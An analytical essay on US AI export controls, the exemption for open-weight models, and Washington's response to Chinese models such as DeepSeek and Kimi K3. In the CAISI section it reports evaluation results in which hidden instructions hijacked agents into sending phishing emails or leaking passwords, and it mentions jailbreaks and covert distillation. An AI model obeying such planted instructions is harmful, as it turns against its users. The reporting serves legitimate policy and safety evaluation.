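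Gibson Dunn reports that BIS also quantified the lead by setting the caps for approved middle-group companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the computing clusters it expected frontier training to need. Sullivan had rejected this kind of sliding scale in 2022, but this one applied to partners, and China was to get nothing.

The formal reasons were again about security: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. This is partly because the law has BIS restrict exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy, so BIS gives reasons of that kind whatever else officials hope to gain. In the Framework, BIS quotes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires American "leadership in the science, technology, engineering, and manufacturing sectors". That wording makes an economic lead a security matter. The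 reasons given in an export rule are therefore poor evidence of which prize its drafters cared about most.

### Withdrawing the caps

The Trump administration withdrew the Framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply. BIS said the Framework would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulation and damaged relations with other countries, as quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS promised to replace it with a "bold, inclusive strategy".

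These reasons are compatible with the view that it matters where frontier training happens. They concern the drawbacks of controlling it, most of which affect the market prize. A cap on chip sales also limits American market share, and a middle-group government that reached its cap had a reason to buy from Huawei. The Framework in effect assumed that Huawei could not supply many chips for several years. An administration that measured victory by market share had less reason to risk being wrong about that.

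When BIS withdrew the AI diffusion rule, it told its officials not to enforce it and planned to rescind it formally later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal rescission took another eighteen months.

### Selling China the H20 and the H200

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed a weaker chip called the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration reversed the decision and promised the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

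Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal on CNBC that July. He argued that the United States should sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", and stressed that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

The argument depends on how much work it takes to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Developers usually program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, the company's own software platform, so switching means rewriting and retesting code. As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, most have little reason to do that work. Huawei then has fewer customers, less revenue and less help fixing its software.

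In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance by BIS's measure. This time the government's share was 25 percent. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect the money as a tariff. The government probably chose this arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

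A payment of 25 percent of the H200's price does not make the chip less useful to an army. The payments therefore suggest that officials considered the military danger tolerable, or that they were willing to trade some security for money.

The legal text followed in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for them. China and Macau together may receive no more than half as many units of a product as American customers have received. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

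The rule's background section cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and BIS says the conditions are meant to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This goal is much weaker than Sullivan's, because a country can stay superior while its lead shrinks from five years to one. By approving a chip a generation behind Nvidia's best, the administration had in effect brought back the sliding scale for China. The market argument for keeping Chinese developers on American technology was made in a television interview and does not appear in the background section.

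### The position in late 2026

BIS approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Under the Framework, BIS had planned a basic cap of 50,000 chips over about two years for each country in the middle group, which included NATO members. The number approved for China was more than seventeen times that cap, though the comparison is rough because some of the approved chips may have been weaker and the Framework offered ways around the cap. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in the news site The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

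Few of the chips arrived at first. The committee's records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing caused much of the delay. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China did not let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent until August. Each company's American licences probably covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

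Sales then rose quickly, but Nvidia stopped them while it still had US approval. It sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, and on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had ended, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that quarter's sales would be about 80,000 chips, under a tenth of the number approved. Betz (2026) notes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

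In the same week BIS restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips in other countries' data centres, which they can do without importing any. Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). That is about 760 advanced chips by the Framework's conversion rate. BIS had already confirmed in May that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences to buy such chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)).

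The November rule also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Framework, but it adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on to China. All five had been in the Framework's middle group. The administration had dropped the worldwide caps because it considered them bad for diplomacy, then returned to country-by-country licensing for some of the same partners.

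The press release from BIS (2026) justifies the rule with both aims, promoting "the global adoption of American technology" and stopping others from using sensitive technology against the United States. Unusually, BIS also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This may mean that BIS disagrees with the rule, though nothing in the release indicates what its objection would be.

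### Market share against scarce compute

Supporters of chip sales overlook the Chinese government's role, though their account of how companies behave is reasonable. Beijing has funded a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, long before the American controls, and sees dependence on Nvidia as a weakness. The Financial Times reported that regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 after Chinese leaders found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting. James judged that Chinese chips already dominated the home market by the time the first H200s arrived.

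Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had long argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He had an obvious commercial interest, but he could fairly reply that a policy of selling to China never got a proper test. Washington restricted chips, allowed them, restricted them again and then charged for them. No sensible Chinese company would rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time, so the 2026 sales are weak evidence of what steady access would have done. Steady access may not be possible, however, because any administration would find it hard to carry out a policy that requires Chinese companies to trust Washington for a decade.

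Opponents of chip sales to China argue that compute is China's scarcest input. China has plenty of engineers and electricity, and its companies can learn from published research, but it cannot make enough advanced chips. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia's H20 chip was better than anything China could produce in quantity and would speed up its AI development. Later that month, twenty former officials and other experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued similarly and warned of military uses. They said the H20's low rank among Nvidia's products did not matter, because the chip was well suited to running models and China was short of chips for that.

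The general claim is strong, and BIS has described training compute as "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model", but the military part is weaker. Target recognition in a drone runs on a small chip, and a planning system for a general staff might need a few thousand large ones. China can make or smuggle that many, and its government can give the armed forces priority. Any shortage would then mainly affect companies that train frontier models or sell AI services to the public. Chip controls are thus better suited to slowing Chinese frontier research and adoption than to stopping the weapons and logistics systems that BIS named in 2022. The exception would be military work that needs huge amounts of compute, such as running thousands of AI agents to search for software vulnerabilities.

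Some sales might satisfy both sides. If Huawei could make a million chips of a given quality, selling China a million slightly better ones might take Huawei's customers, but it would also double China's supply. Selling fewer would add less compute but leave more of the market to Huawei. The January rule caps sales to China at half of sales to American customers, which does not settle this trade-off because the cap depends on how many chips Americans buy rather than how many China can make.

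### Chips when the models are free

Chip controls can still constrain a Chinese company that downloads a good open-weight model. The company has less need to train its own model, but it needs chips to run the one it downloaded, and each chip can serve only so many users at once. Although copying the weights costs almost nothing, a second data centre to run them costs as much as the first.

If the United States and China both ran the same free model, the Americans could run about seven copies for every Chinese one, by Kahl's estimate of how much compute each country's companies control. They could use the extra copies to serve more customers, test more drug candidates or do more AI research. The American lead would then come entirely from compute, so in this sense chip controls matter more when models are free.

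Chip controls can limit work that requires running many copies of a model. But some dangerous work, such as designing one cyberattack, needs only a few copies, and a state with several hundred chips could do it with a downloaded model no matter how strict the controls were. Freely downloadable models therefore make chip controls less useful for keeping a capability from China, but more useful for limiting how widely China can use it. That limit loosens over time if developers find ways to run equally good models on fewer chips.

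None of the official justifications above makes this argument. The closest is a remark Gibson Dunn attributes to BIS, that copied weights can go anywhere in the world instantly. BIS used it to justify controlling the weights of closed models, but could equally have concluded that weights are nearly impossible to contain and that chips are the better thing to control. The policy in the January 2025 fact sheet even conflicts with this argument. It aims to stop countries of concern from *training* advanced AI on American chips sold abroad while "still permitting access for general-purpose applications", from telecommunications to banking, yet those applications are where extra compute is useful if a free model is good enough.

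Later rules cover running models as well as training them. The January 2026 rule requires Chinese buyers of the H200 to limit remote customers' access for both purposes, and the November threshold of about 760 chips is far below what frontier training needs. These provisions are consistent with the argument, but BIS says they are meant to prevent evasion.

Lennart Heim, writing for RAND in 2025, argued that the United States could keep an advantage even if Chinese models caught up, because it had more compute to run AI for more users. Compute also matters in the competition for markets, since a Chinese laboratory short of chips may publish an excellent model but have to leave much of the work of serving it to American cloud companies.

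## US controls on AI models and the exemption for open weights

In January 2025 the United States put export controls on AI models for the first time. The controls applied only to the weights of closed models, and they covered fewer closed models each time someone published a larger open one. The Trump administration dropped the controls before companies had to comply. Its own review of new models, set up in 2026, reportedly also leaves out open-weight models.

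### The 2024 advice to monitor

The exemption for open weights rests on *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA is a part of the Commerce Department that advises the president. "Dual-use foundation models" is the official term for large general-purpose models that could also threaten security.

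NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three government options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring open models while preparing to act, and accepting and promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring. It found too little evidence about "marginal risks", meaning the extra danger from publishing a model compared with what people can already do without it. It also saw benefits in openness, and the NTIA (2024) fact sheet mentions small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals, who could build on earlier work.

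NTIA's advice was provisional, because it wanted to keep the option of restricting some future models if their risks came to outweigh their benefits. It suggested watching closed models for early warning, since their abilities were "good indicators" of what open models would later be able to do. It therefore wanted audits especially of closed models that were more capable than the best open ones. Six months later, BIS used almost the same threshold for its controls.

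### How control number 4E091 worked

In the January 2025 Framework, BIS added the weights of certain AI models to the American export control list under classification number 4E091. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes the entry, which covered any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and BIS counted those in the main training run and in any later training.

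A common way to estimate the total is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models of 2024, had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is a little over a third of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released a few weeks before the Framework, used only 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same method gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for its training, or a thirtieth of the threshold.

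A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security would normally approve it for 18 close allies and refuse it for other countries. American and allied companies could still keep weights in their own data centres in most of those countries if they met strict security rules. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required, for example, that the weights sit on machines that held no other organisation's data. If somebody could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to narrow that connection to a well-defined interface and review it thoroughly.

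BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on controlled chips. As Gibson Dunn noted, that would have covered nearly all of them.

These rules restricted who could possess a model but did not restrict its use. In the introduction to the rule, BIS promised "continued global access" to even the most advanced models through applications and programming interfaces. A Brazilian company could query an American model but could not normally obtain its weights.

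Open-weight models needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described this as "consistent with its general practice" and cited a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). American export rules have long excluded most published material, such as journal articles. The exemption also covered publishing itself. BIS said that nothing in its data-centre guidelines was to "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

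An American developer that wanted to sell the weights of a very advanced model to one bank in Brazil would have needed a licence and probably been refused, but it could have put the same weights on a public website without permission. The Chinese army could then have downloaded them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also exempted closed models that were "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models", even if their training had passed 10^26 operations, according to its press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). ArentFox Schiff explains that the comparison used training operations, so the threshold could "float upwards" as developers published larger open-weight models. A company could make the comparison itself using official guidance or ask BIS to classify its model.

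The controls made a similar allowance for a company that trained an open model further and kept the result private. It needed a licence only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

### When a larger open model appears

If $O$ is the number of operations used to train the most advanced open model, the effective threshold for a closed model was

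$$T = \max(10^{26},\ O)$$

Suppose one American company has a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the original threshold, and another has a frontier model trained with 5 × 10^26. The table shows what happens to each model as larger open models appear.

| Most advanced open model | Effective threshold | Closed model just above 10^26 | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
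| 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |
| 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Free to export | Controlled |
| 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | Free to export | Free to export |

In the second row, the smaller closed model has not changed, but it is no longer worth controlling because a spy who stole it would have a worse model than anyone can download for free. BIS still controls the frontier model because it remains well ahead of any public model. In the third row, BIS would control neither model, and the control would cover nothing until somebody trained a larger closed model.

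BIS apparently reasoned this way. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS as writing that anyone who wanted to threaten American security would have "no incentive to divert" the weaker closed models. LessWrong rejected the post as machine-written, so it is a poor source for exact wording, but the quotation fits how the rule worked.

In its export controls, BIS therefore valued a closed model by how far it led the best open one. A better open model would reduce what the United States had to protect, unless the best closed models improved by as much. BIS was judging security value, so a closed model it no longer controlled could still earn its developer a lot of money.

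Training operations are a crude measure of such a lead. DeepSeek-V3 was a strong model, but it was trained with a thirtieth of the threshold number of operations, so it would not have raised the threshold. An inefficiently trained open model could raise the threshold and exempt closed models that were better than it. A closed model might also be weaker overall but unusually good at one dangerous task, such as designing a virus, so an adversary would still have a reason to steal it.

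Companies never had to comply with Control 4E091, so nobody found out how much these problems mattered in practice. The control is therefore mainly evidence of how the Biden administration reasoned.

### Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). He again named "global AI dominance" as an aim without defining it. Most of the order is about defending government and private computer systems. The part on new models gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

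Under the 2026 threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, would use a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations to decide which ones count as a "covered frontier model". What a model can do is a better guide to danger than the number BIS had used, but that number was public and any company could check it against its own records.

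The other was a voluntary framework for developers of these models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose which partners got it early. Those partners could then use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software, such as a power company's, before attackers had an equally capable model.

Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. The order does not mention open weights. It defines covered models by their cyber ability, not by how developers release them, so an open-weight model could qualify.

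According to press reports, officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Insiders cited in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* said that it covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. The White House had not commented on the exclusion of open models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework explicitly exempts open models or officials think none of them is advanced enough to be covered.

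Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that whatever triggers a review, officials should also consider how the developer plans to release the model, including whether it will publish the weights. This would make open release a reason for more scrutiny, whereas the reported framework exempts open-weight models from review.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

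Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos available to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, possibly because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

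The reasons for the decision are less certain. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which apparently prompted the decision. The article calls the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and suggests that hostility towards Anthropic may have played a part.

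Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. A company has a strong reason to take part once it has seen the government withdraw a competitor's product.

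Just Security had argued that the president could not lawfully create a permit system unless an existing law or a new one from Congress authorized it, and that the order cited no such law. Export controls gave the Commerce Department another way to require permits, at least for a few weeks.

In the 2025 Framework, BIS controlled the weights of closed models but let foreigners keep using the models. The June 2026 measure also reversed this policy, as the Commerce Department stopped the use of two models whose weights Anthropic had never published.

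These controls would not have worked on an open-weight model, because people who had already downloaded it could have kept running it. Controls on a closed model are also easier to undo if they turn out to be a mistake. The Commerce Department's controls on Fable 5 lasted 19 days.

### Why the government exempts open models

The simplest explanation for the exemption is that published weights cannot be recalled, but this only justifies exempting models that are already public. It doesn't explain why BIS let developers publish new models of any size, because the government has more reason to check a model before release if the release is permanent.

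The NSA's test under the 2026 framework measures a model's cyber ability, and 30 days' warning would help a hospital or a bank fix its software whether the model was open or closed. Tech Brew suggests that a safety review would achieve little for an open model because anyone can strip out the safeguards. That would be true of a review that tested safeguards rather than cyber ability.

Free-speech law may also help explain why BIS's 2025 rule controlled private transfers of model weights but not their publication. The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to stop people from publishing things, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects computer source code. Whether it also protects model weights, which people don't write and can't read, is unsettled, so BIS may have worried that it would lose in court if it restricted publication.

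Still, officials don't seem to have thought that the law completely barred them from restricting open models. NTIA wanted to keep the option of restricting future ones, which would make little sense if the Constitution ruled it out. The export regulations already cover some published files, such as instructions for 3D-printing guns. China's draft export controls of October 2026 also exempt technology that is already public, and the First Amendment can't be the reason for that. Free speech also doesn't explain the 2026 exclusion very well, since a voluntary review doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

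Support for American open models fits the 2026 exclusion better. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told Tech Brew that the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source" and wanted it to be the world's preferred choice. Tech Brew's journalist inferred that this was probably the main reason for the exclusion. If so, open models would be a way to win the market prize, as in the AI Action Plan. However, the evidence is an interview and a journalist's inference, not the framework itself. The explanation is weaker for 2025, because BIS exempted published weights from every country and, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, justified this by general "economic and social benefits" that "currently outweigh the risks".

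The remaining explanation is that officials saw the strategic value of AI in the most advanced closed models. The best evidence is the floating threshold in 4E091, which lifts controls on a closed model once it falls behind the best open one. The other explanations can't account for this. Such a model is still secret, so the government could still control it. Selling it privately to a foreign company is not publication, and lifting controls on it does nothing to help American open models. BIS had a reason to stop controlling it only if the model's security value depended on being ahead of what was public. BIS also wrote that it was addressing "only the starkest risks identified at the frontier of AI development".

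The same judgement may lie behind the 2026 framework, but it doesn't require a separate exemption. If the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, and open models are months behind, the framework already excludes them. Officials may have added an exemption to reassure developers, or because they expected open models to catch up. Or there may be no separate exemption, and insiders may have been describing an effect of the framework's scope.

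If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months on cyber tasks, as Epoch AI estimates, then testing a closed model gives the government about half a year's notice of what open models will be able to do. Officials might therefore reasonably think that they lose little by leaving open models out for now. But the tests would not show which open model will reach the same level or when its developer will publish it, and a model that trails can still do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

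The exemption for open weights would matter much more if an American open model reached the frontier. Its developer could then skip the government's review by publishing the weights, and the model could not be withdrawn even if it had a serious danger that the review would have found.

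## Washington's response to Chinese open models

If American officials believed that open models shrink the prize, strong, free Chinese models should have made them less anxious to win. Two episodes test this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones on maths and coding tests. In the summer of 2026 Chinese laboratories narrowed the gap again with several open models, of which Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused the most alarm.

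Officials' actions are better evidence of how they saw the prize than their alarm, which could have had opposite causes. They might have thought the prize was as large as ever and China was now closer to it, or that free models were destroying a prize American companies already held. If they thought the prize was unchanged, they would work harder to stay ahead. If they thought free models were destroying it, they would try to keep those models out of the market, or stop funding a lead that no longer earned anything. If they saw free models as a way to win, they would want American ones.

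### DeepSeek R1

Trump's first reaction was mixed. On 27 January 2025, as investors around the world sold technology stocks, he called R1 a "wake-up call" and said American industry had to be "laser-focused on competing to win", according to TechCentral. But he also welcomed DeepSeek's cheaper method as "a positive, as an asset", because American companies would use it too and spend less. Nolan (2025), in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, also reports that he thought it could be a net gain for the United States. Trump wasn't arguing that the prize had shrunk, since a cheaper method lowers the cost of entering the race without changing what the winner gains.

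David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models" (Connecticut Public, 2026). In distillation, a lab sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The lab doesn't need the strong model's weights, so keeping them secret doesn't prevent distillation.

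In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published a bipartisan report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. According to its summary, DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, slanted its answers to suit the Communist Party, had very probably used unlawful distillation, and appeared to run on Nvidia chips, many of which American rules barred from sale to China. The committee wanted tighter export controls and preparation for "strategic surprise related to advanced AI". According to the law firm Mintz (2025), that preparation included having the Commerce Department monitor China's "progress toward highly advanced systems".

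The findings on data and propaganda concern user security. The other two explain how China had narrowed the American capability lead, and the committee proposed protecting what remained of it. The summary does not suggest that DeepSeek's decision to give R1 away made the lead less valuable.

The finding on data applies to DeepSeek's own app, which sends what people type to servers in China. An American company that downloads R1 and runs it on its own machines sends no data to DeepSeek. Device bans mostly covered the app. Texas banned it from state government devices on 31 January, eleven days after R1 came out. The Pentagon also barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and other federal agencies blocked it internally, as Senator Tom Cotton (2026) noted in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. These bans protect officials' data but do little to help the United States win any of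 the four prizes.

Some officials wanted to go further. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Commerce also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all these proposals.

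The House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025) quotes the committee's chair, Representative John Moolenaar, as saying in June that the threat was "also who the Chinese are willing to share these immense capabilities with". A free model can strengthen an adversary of the United States that could never have built one, so the United States may lose part of the military prize even if it stays well ahead of China.

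### CAISI's evaluations

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, to test Chinese models, and CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

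The jailbreak numbers look more important than they are, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. The hijacking result matters more for a company that uses the model as an agent. CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read, and agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.

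Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Five months earlier, the House committee had opened its report by quoting an unnamed American executive who put the lead at "closer to three months". Both warned Americans against DeepSeek, though Lutnick cited a large gap and the committee a small one, so the size of the gap evidently had little effect on what officials wanted.

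CAISI later tested four more Chinese models. It evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. CAISI (2026) covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 only on cyber tasks.

| Chinese model and date of report | Capability | Cost, security and use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, updated R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every test | An American model of similar ability cost 35% less; DeepSeek downloads rose nearly 1,000% from January |
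| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Slightly better than V3.1; behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English; a tenth of R1's downloads after one month |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Level with a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one in cyber | No publicly known hijacking attack worked; helped to write software exploits |
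| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Completed 17 of 32 steps of a simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks |

To turn many test scores into a lag in months, CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability $\theta_i$ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

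$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then checks when American models reached the Chinese model's ability. It rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

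DeepSeek V4 trails GPT-5.5 by much more in some subjects than in others. On one set of competition maths problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a set of hard cyber challenges they scored 32 and 71. CAISI's average gives five subject areas equal weight, and the lag would probably look shorter with more weight on maths.

CAISI also takes part in the competition. It belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, and NIST describes it as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Its first report looks most like advocacy. The summary says DeepSeek lags in "performance, cost, security and adoption", but the cost claim is based on a single American model. The same page also describes a surge in DeepSeek's downloads.

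The later reports are more even-handed. By May 2026 CAISI had found DeepSeek's newest model, V4, cheaper than its American counterpart on most tests, and in July it found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open models. CAISI chose its tests for V4 before seeing the results. Some of the tests are secret, which keeps developers from training on the answers but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. CAISI's tests put V4 about eight months behind American models, while the tests DeepSeek chose put it about two months behind, and DeepSeek has at least as strong an interest in the result as CAISI. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private security company Irregular, suggests that the gap may be shrinking on some long cyber tasks.

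### The summer of 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building website interfaces, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But Lawfare quotes Moonshot as saying that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models". Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), published by the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

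Within days, senior officials accused Moonshot of theft, saying it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, but defended open models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disputed this.

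Washington had already objected to the copying of American AI models. Members of the U.S. House cite an April 2026 White House memorandum on "industrial-scale" campaigns to do this through proxy accounts and jailbreaks. The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga, who had sponsored a bill against the practice, called it "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion".

Complaints about distillation are meant to protect the capability lead and the money it earns. They make most sense if having the most capable model still matters. They also give a reason to think the lead will last, because a laboratory that learns by copying the best model has to wait for someone else to build a better one. But copying may explain only part of China's progress, and there is little public evidence about K3. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his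 company's.

The ideas for restricting Chinese models also returned. Some of the officials who had blocked such restrictions in 2025, including Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House. Axios seems to overstate the effect of an Entity List designation when it describes it as effectively cutting off American access. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet CAISI downloaded its GLM-5.2 model from a public website to test it. The list mainly limits what Americans may send to a company, so it could deprive a laboratory of chips without stopping Americans from using its models.

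The voluntary framework that officials finished in August reportedly leaves open models unrestricted after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Officials were separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models. By late November, according to 何's *美議員籲推平價AI工具 抗衡中國開源技術擴張* (2026), they were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose whether they used Chinese models, a milder measure than a ban.

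In a letter of 29 July, Senator Cotton wrote that to stay ahead, the country must "fully capture AI's economic and geopolitical returns" while continuing to build the most advanced models. He wanted customers worldwide to build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". The prize here is the market, and Cotton sees Chinese open models as rivals for it because many customers find them "good enough". He cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese models. That figure probably comes from a remark by the investor Martin Casado about startups that already used open models, in which case the true share of all startups is much lower.

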